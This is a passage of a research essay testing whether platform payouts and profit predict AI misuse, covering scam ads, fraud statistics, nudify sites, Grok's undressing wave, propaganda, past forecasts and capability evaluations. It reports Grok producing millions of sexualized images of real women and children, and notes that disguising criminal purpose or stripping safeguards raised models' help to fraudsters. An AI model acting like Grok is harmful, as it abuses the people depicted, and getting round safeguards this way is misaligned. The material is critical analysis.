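The documents suggest that Meta weighed enforcement against revenue. In one, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and in another it estimated that the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, that limit would let it block only about 4% of the $3.5 billion. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

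Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers are close to a natural experiment. In 2024, scams and other banned advertisements brought in about 19% of its $18 billion revenue from China. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. After Meta paused the team's work and disbanded it, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. The tools for making advertisements can't have become worse and then better within a year, so enforcement is the most likely cause of both changes. However, Reuters had no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the missing advertisers had moved to other platforms in the meantime. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

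AI played a small part on both sides of this market. Consultants hired by Meta found that advertisers used AI to make fake identity documents. When Horwitz placed test advertisements promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's software offered to improve them with AI. But the advertisements ran because agencies sold him access to specially protected accounts for $30 or less each. A forecaster who knew only how well AI writes advertisements would have missed the change in enforcement that roughly halved the problem and then let much of it return.

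### Old frauds and a possible new one

The FBI's figures by type of crime show where victims noticed AI. The totals come from IC3, and the AI-labelled losses in the last two rows come from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money.

| Type of fraud in 2025 | All reported losses | AI-labelled losses | AI share |
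|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |
| Romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

Investment fraud was the costliest type with or without AI, and it accounts for about 71% of the AI-labelled losses. If the label is reliable, fraudsters have mostly added AI to the type of fraud that already made the most money. The small share for business email compromise is more surprising, because deepfakes of chief executives are among the best-known AI crimes. Companies may be worse than individuals at recognizing AI, or such cases may be rare but well known because they are spectacular.

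AI may have changed who can commit fraud more than it has changed the kinds of fraud committed. The UN analyst John Wojcik, quoted in JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech*, said in 2024 that AI had lowered the barriers for criminal networks that lacked the skills for more profitable methods. He did not say how many newcomers there were.

Personally researched attacks on people of ordinary means are the best candidate for a fraud that was unprofitable before AI. CivAI expects cyberattackers to start giving ordinary people the attention they once reserved for millionaires, and the phishing experiments suggest that the first message is now cheap enough. The loss figures don't yet show such a shift. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributed part of the increase in losses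 to a sharp rise in people losing $100,000 or more. The average loss per FBI complaint also rose, from about $19,300 to $20,700. If AI were mainly making victims with less money profitable, complaints should have grown faster than losses, but complaints grew by 17% and losses by 26%. People who lose a few hundred dollars are probably less likely to report it, so this kind of fraud could grow for some time before it appeared in the official figures.

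## Misuse in which money is not the main motive

Fraudsters want money, but many other people who misuse AI want something else. Some make sexual images of people they know, some work for governments, and a very few might want to kill on a large scale. Forecasters need to know more than payouts and prices to predict what these people will do.

### The business of fake nudes

People who sell tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) want money, but most of their customers seem to have other motives. A "nudify" service turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude or a sexual video. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites that do this, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The sites typically give away a few images and then sell credits, or subscriptions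 at about $10–20 a month.

Some sites also pay affiliates who bring in customers. One claims to have paid them $2.6 million at up to 40% of revenue, which would mean that they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Graphika, a company that studies social networks, mentions a claim of the same size in *Don't Look at This Photograph*, but its analysts could not verify it.

In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos estimated the total revenue of 85 nudifier sites for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives the estimate as more than $36 million. Even if the sites earned $36 million in a single year, that would be only 4% of the losses the FBI recorded for 2025 in fraud and other complaints mentioning AI. A forecaster who ranked types of misuse by the money involved would have put nudifiers far down the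 list.

Yet it has many victims. In a Save the Children survey that Lakatos cites, one in five young people in Spain said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* mentions a lower figure, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17, from a survey by the child-protection organization Thorn. The Spanish respondents were looking back on their whole childhood, which may explain part of the gap. Both surveys count victims, and one pupil could target a whole class, so the surveys can't show how many pupils use the tools.

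Cutting off the sellers' payments would be harder than it was with spam. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs of the payment companies Square, Stripe and PayPal on dozens of sites, but did not check whether the sites could take payments through them. Its researchers followed the payments on 28 sites and found that card options led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. One site with over a million visitors a month recruits "dealers", who accept customers' money through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo, much as money mules do for bank thieves. CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* reports that Clothoff, one of the most popular services, uses redirect sites to trick payment companies. The software pirates of 2011 struggled because they had few replacements for a lost merchant account, but these sellers already have several.

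### Users who are not paid

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected about 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms to study the users' motives. Many wanted sexual images of someone they knew, such as a girlfriend, a former girlfriend or a cousin. Others wanted to hurt the person. One asked for pictures of a teacher to endanger her job, and another planned to "leak" a fake nude into a woman's group chat while she was in distress. On the anonymous forum 4chan, users call the people who fulfil such requests "wizards". Some wizards say they do it for recognition, and a few advertise ways to pay them.

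Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people make sexual images and videos with AI without charging. They identified 24,105 of these in 41 days from late January 2026. The most prolific producer had made 780, or about 19 a day.

About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because MrDeepFakes, one of the main sites in the earlier research, accepted only celebrities. A site that sells to strangers does best with famous faces, since almost no stranger would buy a fake nude of somebody's classmate. On a board where requests are free, people ask mostly for images of people they know. A forecast based only on profit would therefore have predicted the celebrity images but missed the images of people the requesters knew.

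The deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares the deepfake forum on each of three other sites with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic forums that had followed the same trend before these events. Afterwards, 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than its control, and a deepfake forum on another site received about 740 more.

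The study concludes that the closure and the law moved the activity instead of suppressing it. That may be right, but the control forums were not devoted to AI images, so if better image generators became available that spring, posts would have increased in the deepfake forums and not in the controls. On one site the increase also began in March, before either event. The evidence that the activity didn't fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that the closure caused it to move.

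To predict all this, a forecaster would have needed to know how many people would make such an image if it took a minute and cost nothing. Neither advertising rates nor tests of image quality provide that information.

### The Grok wave

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. In late 2025, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests to undress women increased during December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

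*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. It estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or about three million, but it also counted images of men and children. The group extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children from 101 found in a sample of 20,000 images.

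Even the lower estimate is 200,000 images a day, about 340 times the output of the 4chan board, though the 4chan images were generally more explicit. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January. Of these, 72% concerned women, and nearly all of those were sexual. Requests about men were more often for images that made them look fat, childish or ridiculous.

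Payment to users explains little of this. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified accounts made only 22% of the images before X restricted the tool. The unverified accounts that made the other 78% were unlikely to be earning payouts from X. Grok also posted the altered pictures itself, so the people who asked for them didn't collect the views. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* does describe adult-content creators who saw a commercial opportunity and asked Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention, but they joined after the trend had started.

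Free access explains more. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. The paywall's effect is hard to isolate, because 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* found it "pretty leaky", Grok's own website still made such images for free, and X added safeguards within days. According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half around the new year to under 10% by 13–14 January. The safeguards were probably responsible for most of that fall, since a paywall can easily reduce the number of images but there is no obvious reason it would change what they show.

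Free access can't explain the timing, since Grok was just as free on 30 December as on 1 January. The jump followed Musk's post, in which he showed a huge audience what the tool would do. Free access also isn't enough on its own. CIR points out that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less visibly, and attributes this to basic safeguards such as filtering prompts. Grok was free, had weak safeguards and was connected to a public feed, and then its owner advertised it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also argues that patterns of deepfake abuse depend on the choices of developers and the platforms that distribute their models.

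To predict the wave, a forecaster therefore needed to know what X and xAI would allow, and money may have influenced that. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk repeatedly pushed a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that Grok went without safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

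French prosecutors suspect that somebody may have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing, according to *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026). The US Justice Department has refused to help with the investigation. The simpler claim, that xAI tolerated abuse because it wanted engagement, fits the argument by O'Reilly and colleagues that a company's way of making money can create risks. But OpenAI and Google also want people to use their products, and they filtered such requests, so the desire for users can't by itself explain why the wave happened on X.

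Some people kept asking Grok to change a woman's appearance after it had apparently stopped complying. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 33,000 such requests in February and over 15,000 in March. The users may not have known that Grok would refuse. But a public request under a woman's photograph can humiliate her even if no picture follows, and that may have been enough for some of them.

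### State propaganda and espionage

A state agency works from a budget, so it doesn't have to recover its costs from the people it targets. Its staff succeed if they obtain the right secrets or satisfy their superiors. Herley's profit condition can't predict which targets the agency will choose, because an agency that wants one ministry's documents can't switch to an easier victim.

Motive may affect who adopts AI first. The suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic described in November 2025 had automated most of its attack work. Nine months later, Lyne and MacColl found little sign of ransomware gangs doing so successfully. DiResta and Goldstein expect spammers and scammers to adopt new tools before propagandists do, but in hacking the order may have been reversed. An agency with many targets and few skilled hackers could gain a lot from automation, while a gang that already has plenty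 of victims gains little. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know what the agency wanted, how short of staff it was and whether the models were capable enough.

Influence operations can produce a great deal of content without reaching anyone. Some of the posts in OpenAI's 2026 cases reached almost nobody, while commercial content such as the Burkina Faso teenager's fake coup video and the YouTube war videos that DFRLab traced drew huge audiences. This comparison is biased, because researchers notice commercial channels when they succeed, while OpenAI looks for influence operations regardless of success. Still, people who depend on views for income have a stronger reason to find out what attracts viewers.

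Governments often hire contractors, whose incentives depend on the terms of the contract. Suppose a client pays $50,000 a month for 10,000 posts. If each post costs $3 to write, the contractor makes $20,000. If AI cuts the cost to one cent, the contractor makes $49,900, whether or not anyone reads the posts. If the client instead paid $5 for every thousand genuine views, the contractor would need 10 million views a month to earn the same $50,000. Payment by volume should therefore lead to large amounts of unread propaganda, while payment by views should lead to something more like AI slop.

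The low reach of many posts is consistent with contractors being paid by volume, but also with incompetence, and such contracts are seldom public. NewsGuard's count of sites from the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516 is equally ambiguous, because it measures output rather than readers. Platform payouts could still indirectly influence who spreads a client's political message. If posts need popular accounts to be seen, as OpenAI thinks, a contractor might do best by hiring people who had already built an audience to earn advertising money.

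### Attacks that need only one willing person

A forecast based on profit describes what most abusers are likely to do. That is enough for spam or AI music, where the harm comes from the combined activity of thousands of people. It is much less useful for predicting an attack meant to kill thousands, because a single person or group could carry one out, and their motive would not be profit.

Suppose that N people could carry out such an attack with a model's help, that a share q of them would want to, and that a share r of those would have the patience, money and organization to see it through. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

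$$1 - (1 - qr)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Nqr}$$

If 10 million people are capable of such an attack, each has a one-in-10-million chance of wanting to kill on this scale, and there are no other obstacles (r = 1), the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. Almost everyone in this example is harmless, so someone studying typical motives would find nothing to worry about. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers who fear such attacks focus on capability, for example by testing what models know about biology.

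The usual reply is that motive and organization have been scarce too. Some trained people could have made chemical or biological weapons long before AI, but very few ever tried to use them. If only one in 100 of those who want to attack could carry out an attack, the chance in the example falls from 63% to about 1%. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was one of the few groups ever to have money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass killing.

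This reply is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat every dangerous ability as a coming disaster, but it is less reassuring about the future. Aum also tried to make biological weapons and failed, so the number of past deaths is small partly because plotters lacked skills that a better model might supply. If access spread to a billion people, the chance in the example would return to 63% even with r at one in 100. AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks might also raise r. A forecaster would need estimates of all three numbers. The history of past plots can help estimate how many people are willing and how many are organized, but advertising prices don't help with any of the three.

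### Counting every motive as a reward

The thesis would be impossible to disprove if it counted every motive as a reward, as a defender might by including gratification, admiration, promotion and revenge. The Grok episode shows why such a thesis would be useless for forecasting.

A defender of the widened thesis, which counts rewards other than money, concludes from the millions of sexualized images that appeared in January 2026 that humiliating women was rewarding. The defender could have concluded that it was not if hardly any had appeared. The thesis fits both outcomes equally well, so nobody could have used it in December to predict the images.

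A narrower fix is to count a non-financial reward when the forecaster can name it in advance, measure it separately from the abuse, and say what should happen when it changes. Humiliation, for instance, needs an audience, unlike gratification. If X had let Grok make the same images but sent them only to the person who asked, people who wanted to humiliate someone should have lost interest, while people who wanted the picture should have carried on. A platform could test this without making sexual images by comparing public and private delivery of harmless edits that mock people. A forum could test for recognition by hiding all thanks and replies from its "wizards". If they kept producing at the same rate, that would show admiration was not their reward.

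Widening the thesis to cover motives such as revenge would still produce real predictions, but they would no longer come from monetization. The original thesis is attractive because a forecaster can look up what a platform pays before the abuse begins, and no comparable figure is published for revenge. Forecasters using the wider thesis would need surveys and experiments for each motive and, for states, intelligence about what officials want.

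The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, may soon test the two versions. If the ban drives away the paid services and the number of fake nudes falls, the sellers' profits mattered more than the users' motives suggest. If volunteers and free tools make up the difference, money influenced who supplied the images but had little effect on how many people wanted them.

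## How past forecasts of AI misuse turned out

The EU's ban on nudification tools is too new to have produced evidence, but enough time has passed to compare several older forecasts of AI misuse with what people did. The best-known forecasts gave no numerical probabilities and seldom predicted amounts, so nobody can score them precisely. A comparison can still show which kinds of misuse the forecasters expected, what they assumed about abusers' motives and what they missed.

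### Attacks that came later than expected

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, or by early 2023. They expected AI to take over the skilled labour in attacks such as spear phishing, which would let more people carry out these attacks and target victims who had not been worth the effort before. Carlini and colleagues made much the same argument seven years later.

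Brundage and colleagues considered incentives, mainly attackers' costs. They argued that attackers would try AI because it was fast and because skilled criminals were expensive and hard to recruit. Their scenarios included criminals who used AI to estimate victims' wealth and to talk to ransomware victims. But they did not compare what different crimes paid, and they gave as much attention to drones and state surveillance as to fraud. In one scenario, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. The scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so it would be unfair to count each one that hasn't happened as an error.

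The general expectation was right but took a long time to come true. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote personalized tweets to lure people into clicking links. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected attackers to use AI within a year. Yet when the five-year forecast period ended, ChatGPT was less than three months old, and the large growth in AI-assisted fraud was still to come. The ZeroFox demonstration was little help in predicting when that growth would happen, which fits the prediction that a surge in misuse depends more on falling costs than on the first proof that it is possible.

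In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing their report, people on Reddit started sharing pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. The report discussed these videos under political security, as an early sign that the public might stop trusting video evidence, rather than as the start of a large category of sexual abuse.

### GPT-2 and the missing abusers

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, produce abusive or fake social media posts, and create spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in stages over nine months while it watched for abuse. In August 2019, OpenAI said that malicious use of the second-largest version could still change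 its plan to release the largest.

The predicted misuse of GPT-2 did not happen. For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues monitored forums where people had organized disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

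Solaiman and colleagues named money, politics and a wish to cause chaos as possible motives, but they sorted abusers by skill and resources rather than by how much the abusers could earn. They also recognized that GPT-2 was still awkward to use. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects, so someone had to read all the output and discard much of it. They expected more misuse once an easy interface existed, but thought it hard to predict when one would appear. ChatGPT provided such an interface in November 2022, and by June 2023 NewsGuard had found 150 AI-written news sites.

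All four kinds of misuse on OpenAI's list have since appeared. A forecaster could have ranked them by looking at costs and rewards. Junk news sites would have ranked ahead of spam, because free text removes a content farm's main expense but saves a spammer almost nothing, although this reasoning is much easier in hindsight.

### Propaganda as a business

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, paid more attention to incentives. Their study grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts and was published in January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but left open how, when and how much propagandists would use them. They listed the arrival of easy-to-use tools among the critical unknowns.

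They argued that cheaper text should make propaganda attractive to more groups and give an advantage to firms that automate it for paying clients. They included a rough cost-effectiveness calculation and argued that countermeasures must address demand as well as supply. They also distinguished writing propaganda from distributing it, since a propagandist needs a way to spread the text and an audience willing to believe it. This distinction has held up well, since the reach of posts in OpenAI's 2026 cases seemed to depend mainly on the accounts that posted them.

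Their prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover also looks doubtful. They reasoned that investigators often catch campaigns by spotting copied text, and a model can word every message differently. But a propagandist who uses a commercial model reveals his requests to the AI company, and OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed several operations this way. Nobody can count the operations that remain hidden, so the prediction may still be correct.

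### Rating the crimes of the future

The most useful exercise for comparing the profitability of AI crimes with their feasibility was a two-day event at University College London (UCL) in February 2019. The 31 participants, from universities, government, the police, defence and business, considered how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), counts 20 possible crimes.

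Delegates rated each crime on four scales:

- Harm (H) covered damage to victims or society.
- Criminal profit (P) meant how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim, which could be terror or a ruined reputation as well as money.
- Achievability (A) depended on whether the technology was ready, available and practical to use.
- Difficulty of defeat (D) measured how hard it would be to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable.

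Groups of four to six people wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a separate grid for each scale. A grid had 16 squares in the shape of a bell curve, with four in the middle column and only one at each end, so a group could not call everything extreme. The organizers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four scales on a common footing. They then calculated

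$$\text{severity} = \min(A + D,\; H + P)$$

Taking the smaller sum means that a crime ranks high only if it would do serious damage and criminals could probably get away with it. But the formula counts profit as part of the damage and not as a reason for committing the crime. If both sums equal 1, the severity is 1. If the crime then becomes lucrative enough to raise H + P to 3, the severity is still 1, although many more criminals would presumably want to try it.

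These were the six crimes that caused the most concern:

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Slightly above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
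| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

### Whether profit or achievability was the better guide

Any comparison with later events is only illustrative, because the categories are broad, the delegates did not say how often they expected each crime, and nobody has scored the outcomes. The 15-year period also runs until about 2034.

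Impersonation and phishing have both become common, but they scored high on profit and achievability alike, so they can't show which rating was more useful. The crimes with different ratings are more informative:

- Delegates thought blackmail would be profitable but fairly hard to automate. Lyne and MacColl found only early signs of it in August 2026.
- Attacks on AI systems also scored higher for profit than for achievability, as did data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the material a model learns from. Nearly all the attacks of this kind in Marchal and colleagues' collection were researchers' demonstrations.
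- Fake news scored below average for profit and above average for achievability, and it has become very common.
- Driverless vehicles scored higher for achievability than for profit, but they have not become an established weapon of terrorism.

Achievability fits better in all of these cases except the last. This counts against the strong version of the thesis, in which feasibility hardly matters. It is less of a problem for the weak version, because the delegates judged achievability partly by whether a criminal could obtain the technology and use it in practice, which covers much of the cost.

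The fake-news result also depends on a mistaken estimate of profit. Delegates thought fake news would be hard to make money from, but the teenagers in Veles had already done so in 2016. The delegates were thinking mainly about propaganda and its political effects. A forecaster who had looked up what advertising networks paid would have rated the profit higher, and the two ratings would have matched.

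Forgery, which meant passing off AI-made art or music as someone else's work, was ranked lowest of the crimes. Delegates noted how limited the technology was and doubted that a fake could fool an auction house. By July 2026, half of the tracks uploaded to Deezer were AI-generated. Most of these aren't forgeries in the delegates' sense, but they show that the delegates underestimated the technology. The delegates also imagined someone selling one convincing work to one buyer, but the money turned out to be in releasing thousands of songs, which could be profitable even if hardly anyone liked them. They also gave a low rank to manipulating YouTube's recommendations and Google's rankings, which is now how many content farms find their audience.

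The UCL exercise had no category for sexual images. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that AI-enabled crime is accelerating particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. The exercise's impersonation and phishing categories cover most of that list, but not the abuse material. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a March 2025 workshop on real cases, mentions criminals who adapted image generators to produce such material, and cases involving thousands of criminal images. The closest item in the exercise was AI-assisted stalking, which also covered domestic abuse and coercive relationships. Delegates rated its harm low because they saw no way to do it on a large scale. Better ratings of profit or achievability could not have corrected the omission.

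### The deepfake election

Many countries held elections in 2024, the first big election year after image and voice generators became widely available. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that many experts saw a "near-certain rise in misinformation", and repeated estimates that AI might soon produce 99% or more of information on the internet. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in his newsletter that it was "pretty much inevitable" that AI-generated misinformation would flood the next election cycle. Brookings described two camps, one expecting a deluge and the other expecting more misinformation but little effect.

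*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user saw few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumed most of them. By this argument, generative AI could increase the supply of false stories but not the time people have to read them.

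They also doubted that better fakes would matter much. Because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. They pointed out that personalized propaganda costs more to deliver than to write, as Kanich and colleagues had found with pharmacy spam.

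Later counts mostly support the forecasts that AI would play a small role in election misinformation. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content on politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine WIRED. They concluded that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones without AI at modest cost. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. AI's share was higher on X, where it made up 7.3% of the misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied.

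The warnings were partly right, because the amount of AI-made material rose. The number of AI-generated images in the CONVEX dataset more than doubled in 2024 and kept growing in 2025, when there were fewer major elections. Axios' experts predicted an increase in supply, which is compatible with Simon, Altay and Mercier's prediction of a small effect on what people see and believe.

Some evidence counts against the demand argument. People now see a lot of material they never looked for. Google sent a large part of the French population to AI-written sites, although visitors stayed only briefly and not everything they read was false. Chatbots may also persuade people better than posts do. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before that year's elections in Canada and Poland, and opposing voters moved by about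 10 percentage points. But the researchers recruited people for these conversations, while a propagandist would first have to get voters to start one. Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside the possibility of chatbot persuasion as speculative. They also warned that their evidence came mainly from rich democracies, and Atherton's search of the local press in Kosovo suggests that fakes in smaller countries can escape international attention.

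Elections since then have tested the argument harder. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote, but a landslide doesn't show what such a fake might do in a close contest. In the American midterm campaign of 2026, Franz and Ridout tracked about $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated advertisements. Campaigns paid to show these to people who had not asked to see them, so readers' demand did not limit how much AI-made political material they saw. That demand may still have limited the effect, since Javaid reported that the advertisements didn't sway voters.

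In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay repeated the argument that the fears were overblown. The 2023 essay had also warned that too much concern about elections might draw attention away from non-consensual pornography, identity theft and scams. Judging by the incident collections and police figures since then, that warning was one of the better forecasts of the period.

### What happens when forecasters underestimate AI

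Recent forecasts of AI's capabilities were mostly too low, so the success of Simon, Altay and Mercier may not justify discounting new capabilities generally. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

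In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of those problems.

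Misjudging how fast costs fall can make the timing of a misuse forecast badly wrong, even when its estimate of the rewards is exactly right. Suppose an abusive item costs $1 to make and earns one cent. The cost must fall a hundredfold before anyone can break even, which takes a little over four years if it falls threefold each year, but only two if it falls tenfold. If the cost fell at the faster rate, a forecaster who expected the slower one would predict the right abuse but expect it about two years too late.

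A forecast that expects little misuse is therefore safer if it relies on a limit outside the model. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied on limits both inside and outside the model. They argued that language models could not truly personalize their messages because they had no direct information about individual users, but by 2026 Czybik and colleagues' phishing system could do so from just an email address. Simon and colleagues also argued that people have limited attention, which does not depend on how good the models are.

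Forecasters can also underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating their consequences. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

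## Adding incentives to capability evaluations

To avoid underestimating AI or overestimating its misuse, a forecaster needs to know what models can do and what abusers would gain by using them. AI companies and government institutes already test capabilities extensively, so the easiest improvement may be to add information about abusers' potential rewards to those tests.

### What three evaluations measured

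*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the AI Security Institute's fraud tests. Each test was a conversation of twelve fixed prompts that followed a fraud from planning to reaching more victims. Some stated the criminal purpose openly, while others presented the same requests as something innocent, such as research.

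On a six-point scale of usability, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave generic information. Only 5.6% scored four or more, meaning a fraudster could use the material immediately. Hiding the criminal purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. Among models altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored four or more.

Mai and colleagues conclude that text models gave fraudsters fairly little help unless the fraudsters worked hard to get around the safeguards. But a fraudster can choose an altered model instead of an average one, and he loses almost nothing by throwing away a bad answer. The tests also covered only text, although much reported AI fraud uses fake pictures and video, and they left out money laundering.

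In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

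Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, overestimating the first about fivefold and the second almost twofold. The people who had AI still got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues estimate that it made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Later models may help more.

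The trial gave participants much of what a real plotter might lack. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers paid them by the hour to attend 39 four-hour sessions. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it can't show how many people would put in 156 hours without pay, or could get into a laboratory at all.

The third example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it first gave access to selected organizations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in its ability to exploit known flaws. The 90% confidence interval ran from three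 to 13 months.

It was less clear how much better the model was at finding new flaws. In May, 21 organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the code of curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save people time.

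The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, however, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The answer matters for attackers' profits as well as for security, because large companies can pay bigger ransoms but tend to have better defences.

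None of the three evaluations estimates how many people would want to use the ability or what they would earn. Mai and colleagues cite the researchers Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, who warn that capability tests can be misleading about risk if they leave out costs, barriers to entry and how far an attack can grow.

### The misuse chain

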